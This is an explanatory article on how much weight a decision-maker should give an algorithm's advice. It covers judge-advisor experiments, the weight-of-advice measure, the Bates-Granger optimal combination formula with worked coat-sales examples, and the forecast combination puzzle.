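# How much weight algorithmic advice deserves: benchmarks for rational reliance

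## What does it mean to give an algorithm's advice a weight?

Algorithmic advice is an estimate, forecast or recommendation that a formula or computer program gives to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may see a risk score next to a patient's file, or a shop manager may see a sales forecast before ordering stock. Psychologists use the word "algorithm" broadly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) apply it to any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, which includes a scoring table that a clerk adds up by hand as well as a machine-learning model.

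A person receiving an algorithm's advice usually has an opinion already, so the practical question is how far to move from that opinion toward the advice. Keeping the opinion unchanged or fully adopting the advice ignores whatever the other source could add. The best position is the one with the smallest expected error, and it can be at either extreme. It depends on how accurate the person and the algorithm are, whether they tend to make the same mistakes, and how well these things are known. Many studies describe people as too reluctant to use algorithms, but that description means little until someone has worked out how much reliance would have been right.

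### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence comes from a type of experiment called the judge-advisor system, which *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) traces to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. A person, called the judge, estimates an unknown quantity. The judge then sees an estimate from an advisor, either another person or an algorithm, and gives a final estimate.

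Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran the experiment with 30 students and 15 questions about the dates of historical events. In the sample question, a student first estimates that the Suez Canal opened in 1905. The question later reappears with that estimate beside "advisor K's" answer of 1830, and the student types in a final estimate. Students earned a small bonus for each final answer with a smaller error than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

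The usual measure of what the judge did with the advice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats next month, an algorithm forecasts 140, and the manager settles on 112. The manager has moved 12 coats toward a forecast that was 40 coats away, so the advice has a weight of 12/40 = 0.3. The final estimate is a weighted average of the first two figures, 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 140 = 112. A weight of 0 would mean that the manager kept the initial estimate, 1 that the manager adopted the algorithm's forecast, and 0.5 that the manager took the plain average of the two.

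### Limits of the measure

If the manager and the algorithm both forecast 100 coats, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Yet agreement is useful information, and it may make the manager much more confident in the forecast. The weight can also be misleading when the two forecasts are close. If the algorithm forecasts 101 and the manager's final estimate is 103, the weight is 3, a huge value for a shift of three coats. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to play city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. For their main summary of the ratio, they dropped all rounds in which the advice was within five units of the initial forecast. The choice of threshold hardly changed the averages in their data, though it could matter more where judge and advisor often nearly agree.

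Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A manager who sees the forecast of 140 and goes down to 90 has a weight of −0.25, and one who goes up to 150 has a weight of 1.25. Researchers commonly reset such values to 0 and 1, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) did in *Algorithm appreciation*. This has little effect when these cases are rare, and in Yaniv's experiment more than 95% of final estimates fell between the initial estimate and the advice. But the reset gives a manager who moves away from an algorithm's advice the same weight as one who ignores it, which is a drawback in research on aversion. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) caps the weight only at a magnitude of 5, to capture people who end up more confident than the advice.

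Averages cause the most confusion because they can hide what individuals did. If ten managers have a mean weight of 0.4, each may have moved 40% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, or six may have ignored it and four copied it, in which case the mean describes nobody. Much of the evidence fits the second pattern. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three advice studies and found in each that the weights bunch at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. The zeros pull the mean down considerably. In one of the studies, judges gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The difference came from their first decision, whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and not from the judges who compromised. Bednarik and Schultze cite four earlier experiments in which judges chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half of all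 cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and used some other mixture in the rest.

The same pattern appears with current AI advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, first on their own and then after seeing a portfolio from a language model. The mean weight, in a version adapted to portfolios, was 0.41, but 77 people changed nothing, and the mean among the rest was 0.51.

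The measured weight also depends on how it is averaged. For advice labelled as coming from a city's own AI system, Liu and Sinchaisri get 0.38 when they average the ratios person by person and 0.65 when they fit a single weight to all of the same 138 rounds together. The fitted weight counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the initial forecast, so rounds with wide disagreement affect it most. A judge who ignores advice 10 units away and then moves 80 units towards advice 100 units away has an average ratio of 0.4 and a fitted weight of 0.79. Anyone comparing weights across studies needs to check which of these the researchers calculated.

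### How people treat advice from other people

People who take advice from other people tend to adjust their estimates too little. In Yaniv's study, the computer picked the advice for each question at random from 50 answers given by earlier participants, who were students like the judges. Nothing suggested that either the judge or the advisor knew more, so the sensible weight was about 0.5. The mean weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 judges averaged below 0.5. Of the 450 individual answers, 58% had a weight of roughly 0.3 or less, 20% were around the middle and 22% were at 0.7 or above. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency egocentric discounting. Logg and colleagues say that people usually move 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice.

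The advice still reduced the average error in Yaniv's experiment from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated that putting 0.17 more weight on the advice in every answer would have lowered the average error from 38.9 years to 37.8 for the more accurate half of the students, and from 50.7 to 48.1 for the less accurate half, a gain too small to tell from chance. So a weight can be well below the best one without adding much to the judge's error.

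Why people discount advice is less clear. Yaniv's explanation is that judges have access to the reasons for their own answer but not to the advisor's. The experiment in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* casts some doubt on this. Participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, even though they received the same feedback on past accuracy in both cases. Neither unequal access to reasons nor an inflated view of oneself adequately explained the difference. People discount advice in this way even when no algorithm is involved, so a low weight on an algorithm's advice may be another instance of the same discounting.

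Algorithm aversion means using an algorithm less than some standard requires. The standard differs between studies. Dietvorst and colleagues meant a preference for a human forecaster over a superior algorithm, but later authors often cite them for a general distrust of algorithms, as Logg and colleagues point out.

Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. When Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a stranger's body weight from a photograph, participants gave identical advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people.

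A judge can show algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion at the same time. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a person's advice a weight of 0.30 shows appreciation, but also shows aversion if the algorithm was accurate enough to deserve 0.80.

### Which weight is the right one to compare with?

Students in Yaniv's experiment actually gave advice a weight of 0.27. Yaniv also used the correct dates to calculate which weight would have worked best for each answer, and these hindsight weights averaged 0.44. Before learning the answer, a student who knew only that the advisor was another student could have justified a weight of 0.5.

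Hindsight is a poor basis for judging decisions. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so for the student who estimated 1905 and received advice of 1830, the best weight in hindsight was 36/75, or 0.48. If advisor K had answered 1920 instead, the best weight would have been 0, because the advice pointed away from the truth. If the answer had been 1880, it would have been 1. Whenever both estimates lie on the same side of the truth, the best weight in hindsight puts everything on the nearer one, and the student cannot know beforehand which one that is. For this reason, Bednarik and Schultze argue that a standard for advice taking must specify in advance the weight with the lowest expected error.

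The optimal weight is the weight on the advice that gives the lowest expected loss, given what the judge can know beforehand. (Loss is the penalty for an error, for example its square.) Any claim that a judge relies too much or too little on advice has to use this weight as its standard. Because judges can also know something about themselves, even 0.5 is a rough figure for Yaniv's students, as Yaniv says. A student with good reason to think she was better informed than her classmates had an optimal weight below 0.5. The more accurate half of the students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. Both are low, but the difference is in the right direction.

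### Error variance, bias, error correlation and calibration

The optimal weight depends on the errors that the judge and the advisor make. Yaniv describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error.

*Error variance* measures the random part, as the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. If the shop manager's forecasts over four months miss by +10, −10, +10 and −10 coats, the mean error is 0 and the variance is 100. An algorithm that misses by 5 coats each time, as often above as below, has a variance of 25. The source with the smaller variance gets the larger weight. In an example from Bednarik and Schultze, the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, so the advice should get 75% of the weight, provided that neither party is biased and their errors are independent.

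*Bias* is the part of the error that keeps the same direction. A manager who misses by +8, +12, +8 and +12 coats has a bias of 10 and a variance of 4. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, or 104, so nearly all of it comes from the bias. Anyone who knows about the bias can subtract 10 from the manager's estimates. Averaging them with estimates from an algorithm that also runs 10 too high leaves the bias unchanged, but an algorithm that runs 10 too low would cancel it.

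*Error correlation* describes how closely the two sets of errors move together across cases, from −1 to 1. The first manager's errors were +10, −10, +10 and −10. If the algorithm makes exactly the same errors, the correlation is 1 and the average of the two forecasts is no better than either. If the algorithm misses by +10, +10, −10 and −10, the correlation is 0. The averaged forecast then misses by +10, 0, 0 and −10, and the variance of the errors falls from 100 to 50, although the algorithm is no more accurate than the manager. Advice can therefore help even when the adviser knows no more than the judge. Yaniv (2006) notes in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* that the gain shrinks as bias or correlation rises.

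Another of Yaniv's 2004 experiments comes close to the limiting case. The computer generated the advice by adding or subtracting between 15 and 75 years from the judge's own initial answer, so the advice carried the judge's own error. The average error fell only slightly, from 65.6 years to 63.4. The judges still gave this advice mean weights between 0.23 and 0.38, depending on their knowledge and the size of the shift. They could not tell that it contained almost nothing new.

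*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often one turns out to be right. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated; if it rains on only 50, the forecaster was overconfident. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated but of little use for planning a particular day. Calibration matters for a judge because the optimal weight on advice depends on the likely size of the judge's own errors. Yaniv asked the students for a range around each initial answer that would contain the true date with 95% probability. A student whose ranges contain the true date only half the time underestimates her own error variance, and will give advice too little weight even if she combines the two estimates exactly as her beliefs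 require.

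## What weight is best when both accuracies and the error correlation are known?

Suppose a shop has kept its manager's monthly forecasts of coat sales for many years, along with an algorithm's forecasts for the same months and the actual sales. From this record, the shop can estimate how large each forecaster's errors usually are and how strongly the two sets of errors are correlated. If the record is long enough, these quantities are practically known, and a short calculation gives the best weight.

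J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published the calculation in 1969, in a paper on airline passenger forecasts that Granger's collected essays reprint as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). They observed that statisticians and businessmen with two forecasts of the same event usually tried to identify the better one and discarded the other. They thought this unwise for anyone who mainly wants accuracy, because the discarded forecast usually contains information that the chosen one lacks. Their motivating example, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits, uses two statistical forecasts of the passenger miles flown in 1953. The calculation works just as well when one forecaster is a person.

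### Deriving the weight

Let J be the standard deviation of the judge's errors, A the standard deviation of the algorithm's errors, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. The standard deviation is the square root of the error variance, so it has the same units as the forecasts, here coats, and gives the rough size of a typical error. Assume for now that neither source is biased.

A judge who puts a weight of w on the algorithm arrives at

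final estimate = (1 − w) × judge's estimate + w × algorithm's estimate

Each estimate is the truth plus an error. Because the two weights add up to 1, the truth passes through unchanged, and the error of the final estimate is the same mixture of the two errors. Without bias that error averages zero, so its mean square is simply its variance:

V(w) = (1 − w)²J² + w²A² + 2w(1 − w)rJA

Combining helps because the weights in the first two terms are squared, so a source with half the weight contributes only a quarter of its error variance. The third term adds back what the two errors have in common, through their covariance, rJA.

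Plotted against w, the variance is a U-shaped curve, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show. It has the height J² at w = 0, where the judge ignores the algorithm, and A² at w = 1, where the judge adopts its answer. At the bottom of the curve the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)J² + 2wA² + 2(1 − 2w)rJA = 0

Collecting the terms that contain w gives w(J² + A² − 2rJA) = J² − rJA, and so

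best weight on the algorithm = (J² − rJA) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors. It is positive unless the two sources always make exactly the same error, so the curve bends upward and the point is a minimum, as the course notes *Combination of Forecasts* confirm with the second derivative. Putting the best weight back into V(w) gives the lowest error variance that any fixed weight can reach:

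lowest variance = J²A²(1 − r²) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

This is never larger than the smaller of J² and A², because weights of 0 and 1 were among the options.

### An example with errors of 10 and 6 coats

If the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 10 coats and the algorithm's have a standard deviation of 6, the variances are 100 and 36. With an error correlation of 0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 10 × 6 = 18. The best weight on the algorithm is (100 − 18) / (100 + 36 − 2 × 18) = 0.82. The table lists the best weight for several correlations, with the mean squared errors of that weight and of two simpler rules.

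| Error correlation | Best weight on the algorithm | Error at the best weight | Error of the plain average | Error of the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.69 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 36.0 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 26.5 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 32.8 | 43.0 | 36.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 32.4 | 58.0 | 36.0 |

The manager alone has a mean squared error of 100 in every row, so even the plain average is a large improvement. The differences look smaller in coats than in squared error. At a correlation of 0.3, the typical error is 5.7 coats with the best weight, 6.0 with the algorithm alone and 6.6 with the plain average.

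A plain average suits two students who know equally much, but it is a poor rule here. It is more accurate than the algorithm alone only if the error correlation is below about 0.07. Even with independent errors, averaging beats the better source only when the worse source's standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times the better source's.

Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, explains how particle physicists use the same formula to combine measurements from different experiments, and interprets the covariance as the variance of an error that both sources share. Subtracting it from each source's total variance leaves the variance of that source's separate error. At a correlation of 0.3, the shared variance is 18, which leaves separate variances of 82 for the manager and 18 for the algorithm. The best weights are inversely proportional to these remainders,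 which gives 0.82 for the algorithm and 0.18 for the manager. No choice of weights can reduce the shared variance, so the final error variance of 32.8 consists of 18 from the shared error and 14.8 from the separate errors.

Shared error usually comes from shared information. If the manager and the algorithm both rely on last winter's sales, an unusual winter will mislead both. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person and an AI system that draw on a common pool of sources. They measure the overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found positive correlations between human and language-model errors on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others may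 have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### More than half the weight, and all of it

Subtracting one half from the best weight leaves

best weight − ½ = (J² − A²) / 2(J² + A² − 2rJA)

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on which source is more accurate. The algorithm should get more than half the weight whenever its errors have the smaller variance, whatever the correlation. If the two are equally accurate, each should get exactly half at any correlation below 1. So if an algorithm is known to be more accurate than the judge and neither is biased, no error correlation can justify the judge giving it a weight below 0.5.

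The correlation does determine how far above one half the weight should be. As r rises, the denominator shrinks and the weight moves further towards the more accurate source. It reaches 1 when the numerator and denominator of the original formula are equal, which means that rJA = A², or

r = A/J

In the example this threshold is 6/10 = 0.6. An algorithm whose errors are 90% as large as the judge's deserves full reliance only once the correlation reaches 0.9, and one whose errors are half as large only once it reaches 0.5. Below the threshold, giving the judge some weight improves the result, however much better the algorithm is. Claeskens and colleagues report that, for any two forecasts, both weights lie strictly between 0 and 1 only when the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger.

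An algorithm's greater average accuracy is enough to justify giving its answer a weight above one half. A weight of 1, which means adopting its answer every time, also requires the judge's errors to be correlated strongly enough with the algorithm's. A person who always adopts the answer because the algorithm is better on average is therefore assuming that the correlation is that strong, and whether it is in real cases is an empirical question.

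The ratio A/J matters because it affects whether the manager's forecast can help correct the algorithm's error. When the algorithm's forecast is 6 coats too high, the manager's will be 10r coats too high on average. With r = 0.3, that is 3 coats. The manager's forecast will then tend to be below the algorithm's when the algorithm's is too high and above it when the algorithm's is too low, so moving a little towards the manager's forecast corrects part of the algorithm's error. With r = 0.6, the manager's forecast is also 6 coats too high on average. It is then as likely to be above the algorithm's as below it, whatever the algorithm's error, so the disagreement contains no usable information.

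Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, describe a forecaster exactly at this threshold, who adds pure noise to the other forecast. If a manager copies the algorithm's figure and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8 coats, the manager's error variance is 36 + 64 = 100, so J is 10, and the correlation with the algorithm's errors is 0.6. This manager's figure deserves no weight, while one with equally large but independent errors would deserve 0.26.

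Information that the algorithm has not already used well keeps the correlation below the threshold. Bates and Granger noted that one forecast may use facts the other leaves out, or may assume a different relationship between the same facts. A manager who knows that a rival shop is about to close has a new fact, while one who has only the algorithm's sales history but thinks cold weather matters more than the algorithm assumes is interpreting the same facts differently. Bates and Granger warned that when forecasts differ only in interpretation, combining them sometimes improves on the better forecast but does not necessarily do so.

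### Why a judge can deserve a negative weight

At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the algorithm's forecast is 1.3, which leaves −0.3 for the manager's. If the manager forecasts 100 coats and the algorithm forecasts 110, the best final estimate is 1.3 × 110 − 0.3 × 100 = 113. The manager should therefore go 3 coats beyond the algorithm's forecast.

This result follows from how the two errors are related. When the algorithm's forecast is 6 coats too low, we can now expect the manager's to be 8 coats too low. A manager's forecast below the algorithm's therefore suggests that the true number is probably above both. Radchenko and colleagues explain negative weights in the same way. Such weights allow a combined forecast to fall outside the range of the two originals, which is where it should be when both err in the same direction. The manager's forecast is still useful for judging how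 far to correct the algorithm's.

For the same reason, the lowest attainable error rises with the correlation only until r = A/J and then falls, as Lista shows. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 32.4, slightly below its value at 0.3. At a correlation of exactly 1, the manager's error would always be 10/6 of the algorithm's, so weights of 2.5 on the algorithm and −1.5 on the manager would cancel the error completely. Lista therefore warns physicists that assuming a correlation of 1 is not always the cautious choice.

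Few people would trust such a correction in practice, and forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. In the example, capping the algorithm's weight at 1 raises the mean squared error from 32.4 to 36. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that ruling out negative weights has the same effect as lowering some of the variances and covariances. Here, the cap is equivalent to lowering the covariance from 48 to 36 and the manager's variance from 100 to 76. The cap is a mistake if the variances and covariance are known exactly. But the best weight is very sensitive to small changes in these figures when two sources are highly correlated and similarly accurate, so Radchenko and colleagues find that a cap can help when the figures are estimated.

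Researchers who reset weights of advice above 1 would miss such a correction, and record a judge who simply copied the algorithm.

### What a wrong weight costs

Using a weight other than the best one changes the final estimate by the difference between the weights times the gap between the two forecasts. At the best weight, the remaining error is uncorrelated with that gap, since otherwise shifting the weight would reduce it further. The variances therefore add up:

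V(w) = lowest variance + (w − best weight)² × (J² + A² − 2rJA)

The extra error from using a wrong weight is the squared distance from the best weight, multiplied by the variance of the difference between the judge's and the algorithm's errors. The truth cancels out of that difference, so the variance reflects how widely the two forecasts usually disagree and can be measured from them before sales are known. A wrong weight adds little error when the judge and algorithm nearly agree and a lot when they are far apart.

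At a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the difference is 100 and the best weight on the algorithm is 0.82. Adopting the algorithm's answer outright puts the weight 0.18 too high, which adds 0.18² × 100, or 3.2, to the minimum of 32.8. A weight of one third, roughly what people give to another person's advice, is 0.49 too low and adds 24. For someone who cannot find the best weight, following the algorithm every time is clearly better than giving it a weight of one third.

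The curve is symmetrical, however, so weights of 0.64 and 1, which are equally far from the best weight, both give a mean squared error of 36. Every weight between them gives a lower error. A study that treats full adoption as correct would count judges who use those weights as too reluctant, although they are more accurate than the algorithm.

Because the extra error grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, a judge who goes only halfway from zero to the best weight obtains three quarters of the possible reduction in mean squared error. In the example, a weight of one third cuts the error from 100 to 56.4, which is 65% of the possible reduction. This helps explain why Yaniv's students, who gave advice far too little weight, would have gained so little from giving it somewhat more.

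A judge can give the algorithm the right weight on average and still get a poor result if the weight varies from case to case. Claeskens and colleagues show that when the weight varies independently of the forecasts, the mean squared error rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. For example, a judge might adopt the algorithm's answer 82% of the time and keep the original estimate the other 18%, with no sense of which cases call for which. The average weight is 0.82, but the mean squared error is 0.82 × 36 + 0.18 × 100 = 47.5, which is worse than the plain average and much worse than always following the algorithm. This matters because many people in advice experiments do choose one estimate outright. Switching between the two can help only if the judge has some idea when the algorithm is likely to be wrong.

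Ignoring the correlation also increases error. A manager who assumes independent errors will use a weight of 0.74 whatever the true correlation is. This adds only 0.7 to the mean squared error if the correlation is really 0.3, but it adds 4.5 at 0.6, where the manager would have done better to copy the algorithm, and 12.8 at 0.8.

The same mistake can make advice harmful when the roles are reversed. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 6 and the algorithm's 10, again with a correlation of 0.6, a judge who assumes independence gives the algorithm a weight of 0.26. The mean squared error then rises from 36 without advice to 40.5. In their more general model, Amin and colleagues also find that a weak AI system makes people's decisions worse when information overlaps moderately and people treat it as independent. In that case, the best policy is to withhold the system's advice until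 it becomes more capable.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that both sources are free of bias. If the correlation is 0.3 and the algorithm's forecasts are 5 coats too high on average, a manager who knows this can subtract 5 coats from each forecast before weighting it, and keep the weight of 0.82 and the error of 32.8.

If nobody makes that correction, the weight has to allow for the bias. Radchenko and colleagues give the general formula, which adds the square of each source's bias to its variance and the product of the two biases to the covariance. An uncorrected bias of 5 coats in the algorithm lowers its best weight from 0.82 to 0.66 and raises the mean squared error to 46.2. The same bias in the manager raises the algorithm's weight to 0.86. If both run 5 coats too high, the best weight is still 0.82, but the mean squared error rises to 57.8. *Recursive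 Organization Improvement* (2026) notes, in its treatment of teams of people and AI agents, that a shared bias adds its square to the mean squared error.

When both forecasts are biased in the same direction but by different amounts, the best weight can exceed 1 even if their errors are only weakly correlated. If the algorithm is 5 coats too high and the manager 15 too high, the best weight is 1.16 at a correlation of 0.3, well below the 0.6 usually needed for a weight above 1. Such a weight moves the final forecast past the algorithm's, away from the manager's, which cancels part of the bias they share.

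A more flexible remedy is to regress past sales on both forecasts. *Combination of Forecasts* recommends including a constant when a source is biased. The constant absorbs the average error, and the two weights no longer need to add up to 1. If both forecasters exaggerate every rise and fall in sales, for instance, the best weights add up to less than 1, which pulls the combined forecast back towards the usual level.

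The calculation also assumes squared error, which treats a miss of 10 coats as four times as bad as a miss of 5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the same weight also minimises the average size of the miss. The choice of measure matters more when errors in one direction are more costly, as when running out of coats costs the shop more than having some left over. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier work showing that the best weights can depend strongly on such asymmetry and on how skewed the errors are. The calculation works only for estimates on a scale, where the judge can settle somewhere between the two, because a yes-or-no decision has no middle position.

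In the formula, the judge's estimate is the one formed before seeing the advice, and the weight is the algorithm's total weight in the final decision. Both points are easy to miss in an organisation. *Recursive Organization Improvement* describes a person who moves part of the way towards an AI agent's answer, after which someone else averages the revised figure equally with the agent's answer, so the agent's answer counts twice. With independent errors of 10 for the person and 6 for the agent, the person should move only 0.47 of the way, because the later averaging raises the agent's total weight to the correct 0.74. A researcher who saw only the first step and compared 0.47 with 0.74 would wrongly conclude that the person was giving the algorithm too little weight.

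The two accuracies and the correlation must also stay the same between the period when they were measured and the period when the judge uses them. Wang and colleagues list stable error variances among the conditions for the Bates-Granger weight. Retraining the algorithm may change both its accuracy and the kinds of mistakes it makes, and a new manager brings a different J and r. A weight calculated from the old records may then be wrong for the new pair of forecasters.

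## What weight is best when the accuracies are uncertain?

When a manager's typical error is 10 coats, an algorithm's is 6, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the algorithm's advice is 0.74. This assumes that the shop knows both typical errors. A shop that installed its algorithm ten months ago has only ten errors from each forecaster to estimate them from. A manager who is using an algorithm for the first time has none, but still has to decide how much weight to give its advice.

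### Estimating the weight from ten cases

Suppose the shop does know that neither forecaster is biased and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. It estimates each forecaster's error variance by averaging the squared errors from ten months, then uses the two averages in the formula. In 95% of such ten-month records, the ratio of the averages is between 0.27 and 3.7 times its true value, and the estimated weight on the algorithm is between 0.43 and 0.91. Near the bottom of that range, the shop would think its manager is the better forecaster. If the shop also estimates the error correlation from the same ten months, the range for the weight widens to between 0.42 and 1.05.

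Whether such a noisy weight is worth using depends on the potential gain. The table gives expected squared errors for algorithms with typical errors of 6 and 8 coats.

| Rule | Algorithm's error is 6 | Algorithm's error is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight, if known | 26.5 | 39.0 |
| Weight estimated from ten months | 28.7 | 42.5 |
| Plain average | 34.0 | 41.0 |
| Halfway between the estimated weight and one half | 29.2 | 40.5 |
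| Algorithm alone | 36.0 | 64.0 |

With the better algorithm, the noise adds only 2.2 to the lowest possible error, and the estimated weight clearly beats the plain average. With the other, the best weight is 0.61, which is so close to one half that even knowing it exactly would reduce the error by only 2.0 compared with the plain average, while the noise adds 3.5. The shop would need about twenty months of records before its estimated weight matched the plain average. After ten months, the estimated weight does better only if one forecaster's typical error is at least a third larger than the other's. A weight halfway between the estimate and one half does reasonably well in both columns, which makes it attractive to a shop that cannot tell which column applies.

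### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have often run into the same problem with real data. Plain averages of forecasts often beat combinations that use estimated optimal weights, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. Stock and Watson named it in 2004, after they combined forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries and found that the plain average was among the best methods (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015, *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*).

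Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to noise in the estimated weights. For example, when two forecasts are equally accurate, the best weight is exactly one half, which the plain average already uses, so an estimate can only do worse. They also support the common advice to ignore error correlations when estimating weights. In the coat example, if the errors are independent, estimating the correlation from ten months of data raises the expected error from 28.7 to 29.8. Even if the true correlation is 0.3, ignoring it gives an error of about 35, compared with 37 when it is estimated. At 0.6, where the manager's forecast should get no weight, estimating the correlation gives the lower error.

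Claeskens and colleagues add that combining two unbiased forecasts with estimated weights can produce a biased forecast, because an estimated weight may be correlated with the forecasts it multiplies.

Qian and colleagues point out that researchers often screen forecasts before combining them, and the survivors are so alike that equal weights are nearly right. A sudden change in the economy can also favor equal weights by making old records misleading. Publication bias may make the plain average look better than it is, since people have little reason to write about cases where it did badly. Qian and colleagues object to calling the plain average robust because adding one poor or redundant forecast can change its performance substantially. If one forecaster already uses everything that the other knows, the plain average remains less accurate than that forecaster alone, however long the record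 becomes. It is then sensible to look for the better forecaster, which is also easier than learning the best mixture because the error added by learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts.

Some of the puzzle may come from weak statistical tests. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated forecasts for which the best weight was 0.25 and tested whether the estimated weight was more accurate than the plain average. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time. A study that finds no significant gain from estimated weights may therefore have missed a real one. Frazier and colleagues blame the usual practice of fitting each forecasting model first and the weights afterwards, and find that the puzzle disappears when researchers fit the models and weights together. That helps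 people who combine statistical models, but not a shop that relies on its manager's judgment, which can't be refitted in this way.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to adjust each combined forecast for the previous error. It returns to the airline example of Bates and Granger, where the combined forecast tended to miss in the same direction for months. Combining the two forecasts had lowered the mean squared error from 188 to 150. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new combined forecast lowers it to 103. In a long-running survey of American economic forecasters, similar corrections made estimated weights competitive where they had performed poorly, though most of the benefit disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. A shop could easily apply this correction when it combines a manager's forecasts with an algorithm's.

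*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial data series, each mixing two standard types in known proportions. The network learns to estimate the best weights and the forecast from a series without first fitting the separate models. Applying this method to a human judge would require simulating the judge's errors realistically, which is much harder.

This carries over only partly to a person with one algorithm. Bednarik and Schultze argue that noise is a smaller problem for a judge with one advisor, because there is only one weight to estimate, and the first column of the table supports them. Forecasters in economic surveys also tend to resemble one another more than a manager resembles an algorithm. So the puzzle is a good reason to average when the record is short and the two accuracies look similar, but not when the algorithm is clearly more accurate.

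### Averaging or choosing

Most judges have no record of errors, only an impression of who knows more. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for revising judgment*, asked when such a judge should average the two estimates and when to choose the one that seems better. Their PAR model, which Bednarik and Schultze summarise, is named after its three parameters: the probability that the judge spots the more accurate source, the accuracy ratio between the two sources, and the redundancy of their information.

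In the coat example, the manager's error is 10 coats and the algorithm's is 6. If the manager picks the more accurate source with probability P, choosing one source has an expected squared error of 36P + 100(1 − P). At an error correlation of 0.3, the plain average has an expected squared error of 43, so choosing is better only if P is above 0.89. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases. Soll and Larrick measured errors by their absolute size, which would give somewhat different thresholds but the same pattern.

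| Algorithm's typical error (manager's is 10) | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 coats | averaging always better | averaging always better | choose if P > 0.97 |
| 6 coats | averaging always better | choose if P > 0.89 | choose if P > 0.75 |
| 3 coats | choose if P > 0.80 | choose if P > 0.75 | choose if P > 0.70 |

These thresholds are demanding, since a manager who chose by tossing a coin would have a P of 0.5. Choosing one source makes sense when it is far more accurate than the other and the judge can easily tell which is better. The case for choosing is also stronger when the sources are redundant or share a bias, because averaging removes neither problem.

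People choose one estimate instead of averaging much more often than this would justify. In Soll and Larrick's four experiments, judges picked one estimate outright about half the time. Those who often averaged were usually more accurate than those who often chose. Still, *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* confirms that choosing a single source can work well in some predictable situations.

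The habit may not be specific to advice. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) gave participants data that several models could explain. The most common response was to put full weight on the model that fitted best. Some participants gave weight to several models, as probability theory requires, but often with systematic errors.

### Weighting with a misjudged accuracy ratio

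Soll and Larrick's model leaves out judges who use a weight other than 0, 0.5 or 1, although their experiments included many. Bednarik and Schultze add such judges, who have a possibly wrong impression of how much more accurate one source is than the other.

Let m be the advisor's error variance divided by the judge's, and let p be the factor by which the judge misjudges this ratio. A judge who sees the ratio correctly has a p of 1, and one with a p above 1 overrates their own relative accuracy. Errors are independent and free of bias. The judge believes that the ratio is pm and so uses

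weight on the advice = 1 / (1 + pm)

The squared error of the final estimate, as a share of the judge's squared error without advice, is then

- weighting: m(1 + p²m) / (1 + pm)²
- averaging: (1 + m) / 4
- choosing: m if pm is below 1, and otherwise 1

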